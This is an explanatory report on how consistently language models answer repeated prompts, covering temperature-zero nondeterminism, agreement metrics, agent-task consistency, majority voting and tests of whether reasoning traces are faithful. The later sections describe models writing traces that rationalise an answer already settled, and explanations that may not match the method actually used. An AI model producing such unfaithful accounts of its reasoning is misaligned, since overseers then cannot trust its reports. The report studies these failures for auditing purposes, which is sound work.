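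When a GPU, the type of chip that runs most models, repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data, the results are identical to the last bit. Engineers often attribute differences between answers at temperature zero to the unpredictable order in which a GPU's parallel parts may finish, but Thinking Machines Lab considers this explanation mostly wrong.

The lab found that the main cause is batch size. A provider processes requests from many users together, and the number in each batch depends on how busy the server is, which a user repeating a prompt cannot control. The software divides up the sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the order of the additions. The resulting differences are usually too small to matter, but they can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. The model then continues from different text, and the responses can diverge further.

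The lab gave the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. They first differed on his birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of New York City. When the lab switched to calculations that add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

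An auditor would have measured an agreement rate of 7.8% by comparing the original texts in full, but 100% by comparing only the date of birth extracted from each.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the GPUs also affect responses under greedy decoding. The problem is worse for models that write long reasoning traces, because a rounding difference in an early token can change the reasoning that follows and sometimes the answer.

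### Identical text and identical answers

Atıl, Aykent and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, measured both kinds of agreement. They gave five hosted models eight multiple-choice tasks and ran each task ten times at temperature zero with a fixed random seed. They defined two rates for $N$ runs:

- TARr@N is the share of questions for which all $N$ raw responses are identical, character for character.
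- TARa@N is the share of questions for which all $N$ extracted answers are the same.

TAR, the total agreement rate, is stricter than the agreement rate for a single prompt because one differing run disqualifies a question. If each run had an independent 5% chance of differing from the usual answer, all ten runs would match on about 60% of questions.

The table gives results for three of the models from the study's earlier version, *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*. The prompts included a few solved examples. Each cell lists TARa@10 and then TARr@10, as percentages.

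| Task | GPT-4o | Llama-3-70B | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following directions | 99.6 / 46.0 | 98.4 / 64.0 | 96.4 / 46.0 |
| Logical deduction | 99.6 / 36.8 | 97.2 / 49.6 | 84.4 / 34.8 |
| Humorous edits of titles | 95.2 / 0.0 | 94.4 / 10.8 | 66.0 / 5.6 |
| European history | 81.2 / 9.1 | 73.3 / 22.4 | 94.5 / 70.9 |
| Professional accounting | 66.7 / 4.6 | 69.5 / 0.0 | 91.1 / 76.6 |
| College mathematics | 50.0 / 0.0 | 25.0 / 0.0 | 89.0 / 76.0 |

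Identical texts should give identical extracted answers, so the gap between the two rates is the share of questions on which all the answers matched but the texts did not. For GPT-4o on the humorous titles, the gap is 95 points. All ten answers matched on nearly every question, but the ten texts were never all identical. Not all of this gap reflects different reasons, because TARr counts any change in the text, even a comma, as a difference.

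The mathematics results also show that consistency can be a poor guide to accuracy. GPT-3.5 gave ten matching answers to 89 of the 100 questions, but those answers were right on only 34 and wrong on the other 55. GPT-4o gave ten matching answers to only 50 questions, of which 44 were right and six wrong. Its median accuracy was 69%, compared with 38% for GPT-3.5, so ranking the two by TARa would have put the much weaker model first. This was an exception, since more accurate models tended to have a higher TARa when the prompts included solved examples.

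Longer responses were less stable by both measures. This fits the near-tie explanation, because each extra token is another chance for a near tie to resolve differently between runs. GPT-3.5's high TARr in mathematics suggests that it often answered briefly.

Atıl and colleagues found that accuracy on the same task varied by up to 15 percentage points between runs. They could only speculate about the cause because they had no access to the providers' systems. But when they ran Llama-3-8B on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimisations, the results were deterministic.

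*Same Prompt, Different Answer* (Rover, Siqueira and colleagues, 2026) compared hosted and local models more directly. It covered 4,104 runs, most of them at temperature zero, on tasks such as summarising a scientific abstract in three sentences or extracting five facts from it. Models reached through a provider's programming interface (API) reproduced their own output exactly 22.1% of the time, while models on the researchers' own machines did so 95.6% of the time.

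Providers differed widely around the 22.1% average. DeepSeek Chat scored 80% on extracting facts, while Perplexity Sonar scored between 1% and 10%. Sonar searches the web before it answers, so some of its variation may have come from different search results. The local models were also much smaller than most of the hosted ones. To separate the effects of model and hosting, Rover and colleagues ran the same Llama 3 weights locally and through a cloud provider. They concluded that the complexity of a provider's production systems, rather than cloud hosting itself, causes the variation.

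The hosted models' outputs were nearly always close in meaning, with an average similarity score above 0.97 out of 1. The low rate of exact reproduction therefore doesn't mean that 78% of the answers changed in substance. However, one wrong figure in a summary may barely lower the score, even if that figure matters most to the reader.

Whether repeated runs must produce identical text or only the same extracted answer depends on the use. A software test that compares a response with a saved copy needs identical text, while a bank that acts only on "approve" or "refuse" needs only identical answers. Neither kind of match measures whether the reasoning is stable, since two different texts can give the same reasons.

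### What N identical answers establish

Suppose an auditor runs a prompt $N$ times and gets the same answer every time. Let $\varepsilon$ be the true probability that a run gives some other answer. If the runs are independent, the probability that all $N$ match is $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $\varepsilon$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$\varepsilon_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/N}$$

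When 20 runs all give the same answer, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of other answers is $1 - 0.05^{1/20}$, or 13.9%. If the rate were higher, 20 matching runs would occur less than 5% of the time.

| Matching answers | 95% upper bound on other answers |
|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 45.1% |
| 10 of 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 of 20 | 13.9% |
| 90 of 90 | 3.3% |
| 300 of 300 | 1.0% |

For larger numbers of runs, the bound is close to $3/N$, so an auditor needs about 300 matching runs per prompt to show that fewer than 1% of users will get a different answer.

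Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, asked models each multiple-choice question ten times. They said a model had "0.99-consistency" on a question if at least nine of the ten answers matched. A model that gives its usual answer 99% of the time will nearly always meet this threshold, but one that gives another answer in 20% of runs would still meet it about 38% of the time. Nine matching answers out of ten leave an upper bound of 39% on the rate of other answers, far above the 1% implied by the name.

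### Repeats that follow a single path

The bound depends on each run being a new draw from the distribution that users encounter. At temperature zero on an ideal machine, the model does not sample at random, so 20 repeats give the same information as one.

The repeated answer may not be the one that users see most often. Suppose a model that assesses loans starts its reasoning with the applicant's income in 40% of runs at a temperature of 1, with existing debts in 30% and with collateral in 30%. It approves the loan if it starts with income and refuses it otherwise. If the first token determines which reason comes first, greedy decoding always starts with income, and 20 repeats give 20 approvals. The formula would put the rate of refusals below 13.9%, but the model would refuse the loan in 60% of runs at a temperature of 1.

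The small differences between hosted runs don't solve this problem, because they depend on server load rather than on the model's probabilities. In the Feynman example, rounding could switch the answer between "Queens" and "New York City" only if their scores were close. The split of 992 to eight shows how often rounding put each answer ahead. Sampling at a temperature of 1 might well have produced a much more even split.

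The effect of temperature on consistency differs greatly between models. Pinhanez and colleagues tested three temperatures on a set of general-knowledge questions. The share of questions with at least nine matching answers was:

| Model | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 53% | 25% | 11% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 96% | 94% |

Repeating prompts at a low temperature would misrepresent the smaller model but represent the larger one fairly well. An auditor cannot know which case applies without also testing at the temperature users encounter. Even the larger model consistently gave a wrong answer to 18% of the questions at a temperature of 0.3.

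Average scores can hide changes in consistency. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (2024) found that temperatures between 0 and 1 made no significant difference to average performance on a similar multiple-choice test. Llama-3.3-70B's average accuracy also stayed at 80.5% at all three temperatures, although its answers to some questions became less consistent.

One model's answers can also vary much more on some questions than on others. *Qwen3 235B A22B Instruct 2507 Behavioral Fingerprint*, a software vendor's page based on an open dataset, lists one-word answers from the model used in the Feynman experiment. At a temperature of 1, the model gave 42 as its favourite number in 22 of 24 answers, but gave crimson, its most common favourite colour, in only 8 of 29. These are small samples from a secondary source, but they illustrate a difference that greedy decoding would hide by making both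 answers look equally consistent.

A cache can produce the same false certainty at any temperature. If the software stores the first response and returns it for every repeat of the prompt, 90 matching answers come from only one run. *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (2025) suggests reusing responses this way so that programs that call a language model give repeatable results, which is sensible for that purpose. Pinhanez and colleagues avoided commercial models in case hidden caches affected their results. Prefix caching is different because it reuses only the calculations for the start of a prompt, and the model still generates a new response.

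Repeats at temperature zero are appropriate if the deployed system also runs at zero, as Shergadwala's judges did. Even then, the bound may not hold, because runs sent within a few minutes of one another may have similar server conditions. For example, 90 matching verdicts from a quiet evening may not represent the verdicts on a busy morning.

### The dispute over deterministic inference

Thinking Machines Lab argues that developers should treat this variation as a fault and fix it. Scientists need to reproduce results, and an engineer who wants to know why a verdict changed has to rule out the server as the cause.

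The lab also gives a reason from reinforcement learning, where one program often generates the responses and another calculates the updates. Because the two programs round differently, the model learns from slightly different probabilities than those that produced its responses. In one experiment, reward collapsed partway through training when the lab ignored this mismatch. Training went smoothly when both programs gave bit-identical results, although a standard statistical correction also worked.

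Joshi and colleagues take the opposite position in *Stochastic CHAOS*, arguing that a single fixed response to each prompt hides the model's uncertainty and the other lines of reasoning it might have followed. They are particularly concerned about safety tests, because rare but dangerous responses may appear only after repeated sampling. For example, a response with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has about a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 independent samples, but greedy decoding will never produce it if choosing the most likely token at each step leads to a different response.

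These objections to greedy decoding are convincing, but they do not apply to bit-identical calculation itself. SGLang, an open-source program for running models, can combine deterministic calculation with random sampling. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the user can attach a seed to each request, which determines the software's random choices. The same prompt and seed then give the same response even above temperature zero, and changing the seed draws a new sample. An evaluator could use 1,000 seeds to estimate how often a model refuses a loan, then replay any refusal exactly.

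Batch-invariant calculation would also help with distributional reproducibility, the goal that Joshi and colleagues prefer, by removing one source of numerical noise. Under this goal, the frequencies of different answers stay stable across seeds, hardware and batches, even though individual responses vary. They want the remaining variation to reflect the model's uncertainty rather than numerical noise. They also accept that bit-identical output is valuable for debugging, for checking that a software update has not changed a system's behaviour, and for some scientific audits.

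The remaining disagreement is largely about whether determinism should be the default, since it slows generation. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, generating 1,000 responses took 26 seconds normally and 42 seconds with the improved deterministic version. LMSYS reduced the average slowdown to about 34%, but still recommends the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

Auditors who use a commercial API may be unable to reproduce a sampled response by fixing the seed. When Rover and colleagues ran their tests, Anthropic's API did not accept a seed, and OpenAI's documentation described seeded outputs only as "mostly deterministic". These auditors can still sample at the temperature users encounter, but they need to save every response.

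## Repeated runs in data analysis and agent tasks

When a model analyses data or works with software tools, the saved response may include a list of findings, a conclusion and a record of the model's steps, and an auditor can compare any of these between runs. How closely runs agree varies widely. Models choosing genes from a table gave the same list every time, even when the list was wrong, while agents testing financial forecasts often reversed their conclusions on the same data.

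### Gene lists that never changed

In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table comparing gene activity in lung tumours and nearby lymph nodes. The main figures for each gene were the size of the difference and an adjusted p-value, both calculated by a standard statistics program. Selecting every gene with an adjusted p-value of 0.05 or less should keep false discoveries to about 5% of the selection. The models had to work from the table without tools or outside knowledge. Riasat ran each prompt ten times at temperature zero.

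To compare two lists $A$ and $B$, Riasat used the Jaccard overlap, which divides the number of genes on both lists by the number on either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Scores range from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. Two lists of 20 genes that share five contain 35 different genes in total, so they score 5/35, or 0.14. Riasat compared each model's lists with one another to measure stability, and with a reference list calculated from the same table to measure correctness. The table below gives the overlap with the reference for three prompts.

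| Task | Reference | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List all genes with an adjusted p-value up to 0.05 | No genes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| List all genes above 0.05 and up to 0.10 | 35 genes | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Choose the 20 likeliest true positives from 127 genes above 0.05 and up to 0.15 | The 20 lowest adjusted p-values | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

On the third task, all three models had a stability score of 1.00, meaning that each chose the same 20 genes in all ten runs. An auditor who only counted matching answers could not have told the models apart.

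The second task has a single right answer, which a spreadsheet filter would find. Riasat also reports what share of the shorter list appears in the longer one, and this share and the overlap score together roughly indicate what went wrong. Gemini's list included all 35 correct genes but had an overlap of only 0.28, so it must have contained about 125 genes. Gemini probably returned all 127 genes with values up to 0.15. GPT-5.2's scores are consistent with a list of 46 genes, of which 26 were correct.

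The third task is harder to mark because the prompt asked the models to consider both the size of the difference and the adjusted p-value, but the reference uses only the p-value. Gemini's perfect score means that it chose the same genes as the p-value alone would select. GPT-5.2 shared only five genes with the reference but may have followed the prompt more closely.

Riasat also tested two wordings of this task. One kept the balanced instruction, and the other told the models to rank mainly by the size of the difference and use the p-value only to break ties. GPT-5.2's two lists shared 17 of 20 genes (a Jaccard overlap of 0.74), Gemini's shared three (0.08) and Claude's shared all 20 (1.00). Riasat treats low overlap as sensitivity to minor wording changes, though he accepts that the emphasis differs. But the second wording changes the ranking criterion, so a model that follows instructions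 may need to change its list. Ranking by p-value the first time and by size the second could produce an overlap as low as Gemini's. These results are much weaker evidence of arbitrary behaviour than GPT-3.5's change of political label when Park and colleagues reversed the options.

Claude's results suggest a different problem. On another ranking task, it returned 20 gene identifiers per run that were not in the table, and invalid identifiers recurred between runs. It also scored zero on the first task, where the right answer was an empty list, so it presumably named genes that did not qualify. There were no significant genes to recover, although Riasat describes this result as a failure to recover them. Claude could have produced this pattern if it ignored the table or never received it in a readable form, and the study does not rule out the second explanation. Repeating the prompt would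 not have revealed either problem. A short program could have found the invalid identifiers by looking them up in the table.

When prompted for a 20-gene list, the model also had to explain in one sentence how it had prioritised the genes. Riasat left these sentences out of the analysis, so the study shows that the lists were stable but not whether the reasons were. An auditor could check whether the explanation changes between runs and whether the list follows from it. If the explanation describes weighing both figures but the list always contains the 20 genes with the lowest p-values, the explanation may describe a method the model did not use.

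### Forecasting verdicts that changed between runs

Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, tested four agents on a longer task. Three used commercial models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra), and the fourth used the open-weight Qwen3-32B. Each agent received 700 months of simulated investment returns and eight possible predictors. It could use up to 40 calls to write and run code before reporting whether its forecasting model would outperform the historical average. Liu counted "will outperform" as a positive verdict and treated "will not" and "no predictability found" as a single category.

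The simulation generated the return in the next month, $r_{t+1}$, from the current value of a predictor, $x_t$:

$$r_{t+1} = \mu + \beta x_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}$$

where $\mu$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. In "null" samples, $\beta$ is zero and none of the predictors helps. In the samples with the strongest signal, one predictor explains 1% of the variance in returns.

Liu ran each agent three times on 20 null samples and 20 samples with the 1% signal. The table shows how often all three verdicts matched and, across both sets, how often any two runs disagreed. The last column gives the share of the variance in verdicts that came from rerunning the agent on the same data.

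| Agent | All three match, null | All three match, 1% signal | Two runs disagree | Variance due to reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 80% | 85% | 12% | 26% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 85% | 70% | 15% | 41% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 70% | 70% | 20% | 46% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45% | 15% | 47% | not reported |

(The 47% for Qwen3-32B follows from its two agreement rates.) These results are good evidence that current models don't always collapse to one answer. Even the commercial agents gave mixed verdicts on 15% to 30% of the samples. With only 20 samples in each set, though, an agreement rate of 80% has a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 92%, so the differences between the three are uncertain.

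Three coin tosses all match 25% of the time, so Qwen3-32B's verdicts on the 1% signal were no more consistent than chance. Agents that rarely give a positive verdict match more often by chance. Over a larger set of 110 null samples, Sol gave a positive verdict in 16% of cases and Terra in 44%. At those rates, three unrelated verdicts would all match about 60% of the time for Sol and 26% for Terra. Correcting for chance agreement, as kappa does, gives about 0.63 for Sol and 0.59 for Terra, which removes most of Sol's lead on the null samples.

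The variance shares are calculated differently. If an agent gives a positive verdict on sample $s$ with probability $q_s$, the variance due to reruns is the average of $q_s(1-q_s)$ across samples, which is half the probability that two runs on the same sample disagree. For Opus this is about 0.06, or 26% of a total variance of about 0.23. The other 74% comes from differences between samples.

Shares like these depend on which differences the total variance includes. Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonBENCH*, ran 12 models 30 times on six sets of tasks and attributed 0.6% of the variance to repeat effects. Their total includes differences between models, tasks and individual questions, and their repeat effects cover only shifts that affect a whole run. If a model's answer to one question changed between runs, most of that variation would fall into the 26.7% of variance they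 could not explain.

The forecasting verdicts probably varied because many were close calls. In the main experiments, the commercial agents gave a positive verdict exactly when they put the probability of outperforming at 50% or more. The average probability attached to a positive verdict was 59% for Opus, 69% for Sol, 66% for Terra and 54% for Qwen3-32B. Unlike a word count far below its limit, a forecast this close to the threshold can be reversed by a small change in the analysis.

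In the 110 null samples, the four agents also wrongly predicted outperformance between 16% and 44% of the time, compared with 8% for a conventional test that adjusted for the number of predictors. Random data often contain a pattern by chance. In about half of 80 null samples that Liu examined, at least one predictor looked statistically significant before any correction. Every rerun on such a sample uses data with the same misleading pattern, so an agent can repeat the same false conclusion. Testing that conclusion on new data is more likely to expose the mistake.

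Liu then told the agents to report outperformance only if the evidence was significant at the 5% level, allowing for every model they had tried. False positives fell to between 0% and 3%, but the agents also missed more real signals. Sol's detection rate at the 1% signal fell from 59% to 6%. Liu ran each sample only once under this instruction, so agreement could not be measured directly. But if Sol gives a positive verdict in 6% of runs, three runs would disagree on at most about 18% of samples and agree on at least about 82%, compared with 70% before. Agreement rate would therefore favor the version that misses nearly every signal.

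### Success and the steps that lead to it

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two sets of agent tasks, with five runs per task and the temperature set to zero for every model that allowed it. The first set, GAIA, has 165 questions that may require web searches, calculations or reading files, and the final answer has to match a reference. In the second, τ-bench, the agent acts as an airline's customer-service representative and succeeds if the booking database ends in the correct state. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because the rest contained errors.

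They measured outcome consistency from each task's success rate. If $\hat p_t$ is the share of runs that succeed on task $t$, and there are $T$ tasks, the score is

$$\text{outcome consistency} = \frac{(2\hat p_1 - 1)^2 + (2\hat p_2 - 1)^2 + \dots + (2\hat p_T - 1)^2}{T}$$

The variance of a pass/fail result is $\hat p_t(1-\hat p_t)$, which is at most 0.25. Dividing by 0.25 and subtracting from 1 gives $1 - 4\hat p_t(1-\hat p_t)$, which equals $(2\hat p_t-1)^2$. With five runs, a task can have only three scores:

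| Successful runs out of five | Score for the task |
|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1.00 |
| 1 or 4 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.04 |

An agent that fails every task in every run has $\hat p_t = 0$ for every task, so each task scores $(-1)^2 = 1$ and the agent's outcome consistency is perfect. Rabanser and colleagues intended to separate consistency from ability, because people can plan around failures that always occur on the same tasks. Suppose two agents each succeed in 60% of runs. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks scores 1, while an agent with a 60% chance on every task has an expected score of only about 0.23.

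The group's online results show how similar consistency scores can come from opposite behaviour. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page lists an accuracy of 20.5% on τ-bench and an outcome consistency of 0.76, while the *GPT-5.5* page lists 79.5% and 0.83. These figures fit three runs per task rather than five. If there were three, Claude 3 Haiku had the same outcome in every run on 19 of the 26 tasks, and at least 16 of those were failures. GPT-5.5 had the same outcome in every run on 21 tasks, and at least 18 of those were successes.

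An agent's accuracy also affects the consistency score it would get by chance. On Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA* page, an agent with 20.0% accuracy has an outcome consistency of 0.72, while one with 74.7% accuracy has 0.64. If each agent's chance of success did not vary between tasks, their expected scores over five runs would be about 0.49 and 0.40. Much of the less accurate agent's lead could therefore come from its success rate being further from 50%.

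Outcome consistency measures whether repeated runs all succeed or all fail, not whether their final answers match. An agent that gives five different wrong answers to a GAIA question gets a perfect consistency score for that question because it fails every time. Outcome consistency can therefore be high without output collapse.

Rabanser and colleagues used two further measures to compare the agents' steps. The first ignores their order. It calculates what share of a run's actions were of each type, such as searching or running code, and compares two runs with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

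$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

Here $P$ and $Q$ are the shares in the two runs, $M$ is their average, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In bits, the result is 0 for identical shares and 1 for runs with no action types in common. The consistency score is 1 minus the average result over all pairs of runs.

The second measure takes order into account. It takes the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence of actions into the other, and divides it by the length of the longer sequence. Again, the consistency score is 1 minus the average. Suppose one run is search, read, search, calculate, and another is search, search, read, calculate. They use the same actions equally often, so they score 1 on the first measure. Turning one sequence into the other takes two changes, and each sequence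 has four actions, so they score 0.5 on the second.

The agents scored substantially higher on the first measure than on the second. Rabanser and colleagues call this a "what but not when" pattern, because agents choose similar kinds of action in each run but vary the order. The GAIA agent with 74.7% accuracy scored 0.69 on the first measure and 0.49 on the second. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it in every run. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

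The gap between the two measures may exaggerate the importance of order, because they use different scales. If one run has six searches and four reads, and another has four searches and six reads, the first measure gives 0.97. The second gives at most 0.80, whatever the order, because at least two of the ten actions have to change. Neither measure necessarily detects differences in the evidence an agent used, because two searches for different things count as the same type of action.

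Steps can also vary much more at one stage of a task than at another. In *Discovering Models for Experimental Quantum Systems with Agentic AI*, Kleidermacher, Windt and colleagues (2026) had an agent plan the analysis of each of two physics experiments 30 times. They compared the plans using the F1 score, which divides twice the number of shared items by the combined length of the two lists. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the scores were 0.64 and 0.84 for the physical models the agent proposed to test, but 0.38 and 0.30 for the papers it read. When the researchers fixed the plan and repeated only the analysis 35 times, the results hardly changed. For each physical quantity they compared, the middle half of the estimates spanned less than 2% of its median.

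An auditor who repeated only the analysis would miss the variation in planning, though that variation might not have changed every result. For one experiment, the agent fitted 32 physical models, and nearly all gave similar values for the main quantity.

### How the answer format affects agreement

The gene lists were more stable than the forecasting verdicts, even though there were far more possible lists than verdicts. There are about $10^{23}$ ways to choose 20 genes from 127, so two random lists would almost never match. A forecasting agent had only two possible verdicts after Liu combined the negative ones, so two random verdicts would match half the time. The number of possible answers does not explain the difference in stability, because having more options should have made the gene lists vary more.

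A more likely explanation is that the tasks required different kinds of work. The gene task required one response based on a table that already contained the relevant statistics, and a model could complete it by applying a fixed rule. The forecasting agents had to choose which models to try, write code and judge weak evidence, so their runs could diverge at many points. Riasat's use of temperature zero also favoured agreement, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because many of the agents Rabanser and colleagues tested at the same setting succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

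The output format affects which differences an auditor can see. A list shows every gene that a model wrongly includes or leaves out, although Jaccard overlap ignores their order. A forecasting verdict omits the predictors and methods behind it, so two agents could agree for unrelated reasons. Pass/fail scoring puts all wrong answers in one category, which can make failures look more consistent than they are.

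If Riasat's second task had been a yes/no question about whether any genes had an adjusted p-value above 0.05 and up to 0.10, a "yes" from GPT-5.2 and Gemini would have been stable and correct. But the auditor would not have discovered that one model's list had about 20 wrong genes and the other's about 90.

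## Mathematics problems solved by several routes: when varied reasoning is harmless

Varied reasoning behind a uniform answer can be harmless. A mathematics problem often has several valid solutions, and people trust a result more when more than one method leads to it. Majority voting over sampled solutions uses the same idea. This is the best argument against worrying about output collapse, but it holds only if the solutions do not share an error and the answer depends on them.

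### Three derivations of one total

Suppose five friends buy theatre tickets at $8 each and pay a single booking fee of $10. Three runs of a model all give a total of $50, with these derivations:

1. Five tickets cost $40. The fee is $10. The total is $50.
2. Each person's share of the fee is $2. Each person pays $10. The total is $50.
3. Six tickets cost $48. The fee is $2. The total is $50.

The first two are valid. The third counts one ticket too many, which adds $8, and mistakes one person's share of the fee for the whole fee, which removes $8. The errors cancel, so the agreement rate is 100%.

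Changing the ticket price exposes the mistake. At $9 a ticket, the first two derivations give $55 and the third gives $56. For $n$ people, a ticket price of $p$ and a fee of $f$, the first two are the same calculation in a different order:

$$np + f = n\left(p + \frac{f}{n}\right)$$

The first two routes agree for any values, so it doesn't matter which one the model writes. The third computes $(n+1)p + f/n$, which gives the right total only when $p = f - f/n$, as is the case here.

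The rationales in the earlier loan example are different, because they can lead to opposite decisions about the next applicant.

In *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*, Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026) use the term "silent reasoning failure" for a right answer with an invalid derivation. In their example, a model has to find the profit on an item bought for $40 and sold for $55. It calculates 55 − 40 = 10, adds an unexplained "$5 adjustment" and gives the correct answer of $15.

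### When agreement is evidence

In 2022, Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency, a method of voting over sampled solutions. It relies on mistakes leading to different answers, an assumption that *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) also states.

The vote can therefore succeed even when most solutions are wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a model that is right only 30% of the time. If it gives each of seven wrong answers 10% of the time, the correct answer will probably win a vote of 40 samples. But if it gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, that answer will usually win, and taking more samples makes this more likely.

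Shared errors also limit what unanimous agreement can establish. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a problem's wording misleads the model in the same way every time, so that every run gives the same wrong answer. Otherwise, each run is independently right with probability $q$. Ignoring the rare cases in which independent mistakes coincide, the probability that a unanimous answer from $n$ runs is right is

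$$P(\text{right} \mid n \text{ agree}) \approx \frac{0.9\,q^n}{0.9\,q^n + 0.1}$$

With $q = 0.8$, this probability is 82% for three runs, 49% for ten and 9% for twenty. Twenty independent solutions would probably include a few slips, so complete agreement points to a shared error. With $q = 0.99$, the probability for twenty runs is 88%. In this example, it cannot exceed 90%, however many runs agree.

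Changing the prompt can make the solutions less alike. Lai and colleagues had models rewrite mathematics questions in several ways and took a majority vote over the results. Qwen2.5-7B solved 63.6% of 500 competition problems in their original wording, and none of the four rewriting set-ups did better. The vote over all five solved 72.4%, which suggests that different wordings led to different mistakes. For the larger Qwen2.5-72B, the vote solved 67.0%, less than the 74.0% from its best set-up, but it included two set-ups that had scored 24% and 22%.

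Repeated runs of one prompt may consider many of the same answers. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) recorded the answers that the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b seemed confident in partway through a reasoning trace but later dropped. Across pairs of traces for the same problem, the sets of dropped answers had a median Jaccard overlap of 0.71. Some of the shared answers may be intermediate results that any solution passes through, but this much overlap makes it hard to treat the traces as independent attempts.

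### How often the working is invalid

Most reasoning traces are hard to check automatically. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) used iGSM, a generator of school mathematics problems that records which quantities each calculation needs, so a program can check every step of a solution. They trained small models (124 million parameters) on valid solutions of up to 15 operations and tested them on 4,096 problems at each difficulty level.

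| Operations needed | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 | 7.5% |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 | 31.6% |

A correct answer was good evidence of valid reasoning on problems like those in training, but much weaker evidence on longer problems. Of the 750 invalid traces on 23-operation problems, 384 had correct arithmetic and defined every symbol, but nearly all of these used the wrong quantity at some step. An auditor could find the mistake only by comparing the trace with the problem.

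The 31.6% probably overstates how often cancelling errors occur elsewhere. The program could not parse 352 of the 750 traces, so those may have been garbled rather than wrong. It also rejected any step that used the wrong quantity, even if that quantity had the right value. iGSM also does all arithmetic modulo 23, keeping only the remainder after division by 23. With only 23 possible answers, a mistake is more likely to lead to the right answer by luck, and a model that always answered 0 would be right about 15% of the time.

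### Does the answer depend on the trace?

A valid trace can still be irrelevant to how the model reached its answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a trace faithful when it reflects the intermediate information the model relied on. In the ticket problem, a model might recall the answer 50 at once and then write a trace that is valid but unfaithful.

Repeated sampling cannot detect this. The probability of seeing trace $r$ with answer $a$ can be written in two ways:

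$$p(r)\,p(a \mid r) = p(a)\,p(r \mid a)$$

A model may reason first and then answer, or it may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it. Both processes can produce exactly the same runs. If the model settles first, the varied traces are rationalisations, and whether they agree does not measure the computation that produced the answer. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to alter the trace and see whether the answer changes.

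*Lie to Me* (2026) reviews earlier experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut reasoning traces short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased the text. Several recent experiments have refined these methods.

#### Cutting the trace short

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) stopped DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B partway through their reasoning and made them choose an answer. They also trained probes, small classifiers that predict the final answer from a model's internal activations. For comparison, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash read the same partial reasoning and try to identify the answer from the text alone.

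On MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test that mostly requires recall, the forced answers and probes matched the final answer early in the trace, while Gemini could not identify it until later. On GPQA-Diamond, which has harder, graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between how fast the probe and Gemini improved over the trace. A difference near 0 means the text revealed the answer about as fast as the model reached it. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227.

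Part of the gap may come from Gemini's caution, because the prompt allowed it to say that the trace did not yet point to an answer. But the forced answers don't depend on Gemini, and they also show that the models often had an answer to the easier questions from the start.

Scalena and colleagues cut traces off after each sentence and measured the model's confidence in its answer each time. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. Across four sets of problems, Google's gemma-4-26B reached it after 13% to 23% of the trace on average, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. Traces often contained further checks or doubts after this point, but removing them made almost no difference to the answer.

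#### Changing the numbers

Scalena and colleagues then altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to the AIME 2025 competition problems by adding or subtracting up to 5. The table gives the share of runs that kept the original answer.

| Numbers altered | Changes up to the boundary | Changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

These results are good evidence that the answers depended on the earlier part of the trace, although the comparison is slightly biased towards this conclusion. When the researchers altered the later part, the model could still read the intact earlier part, but when they altered the earlier part, they also removed everything after it.

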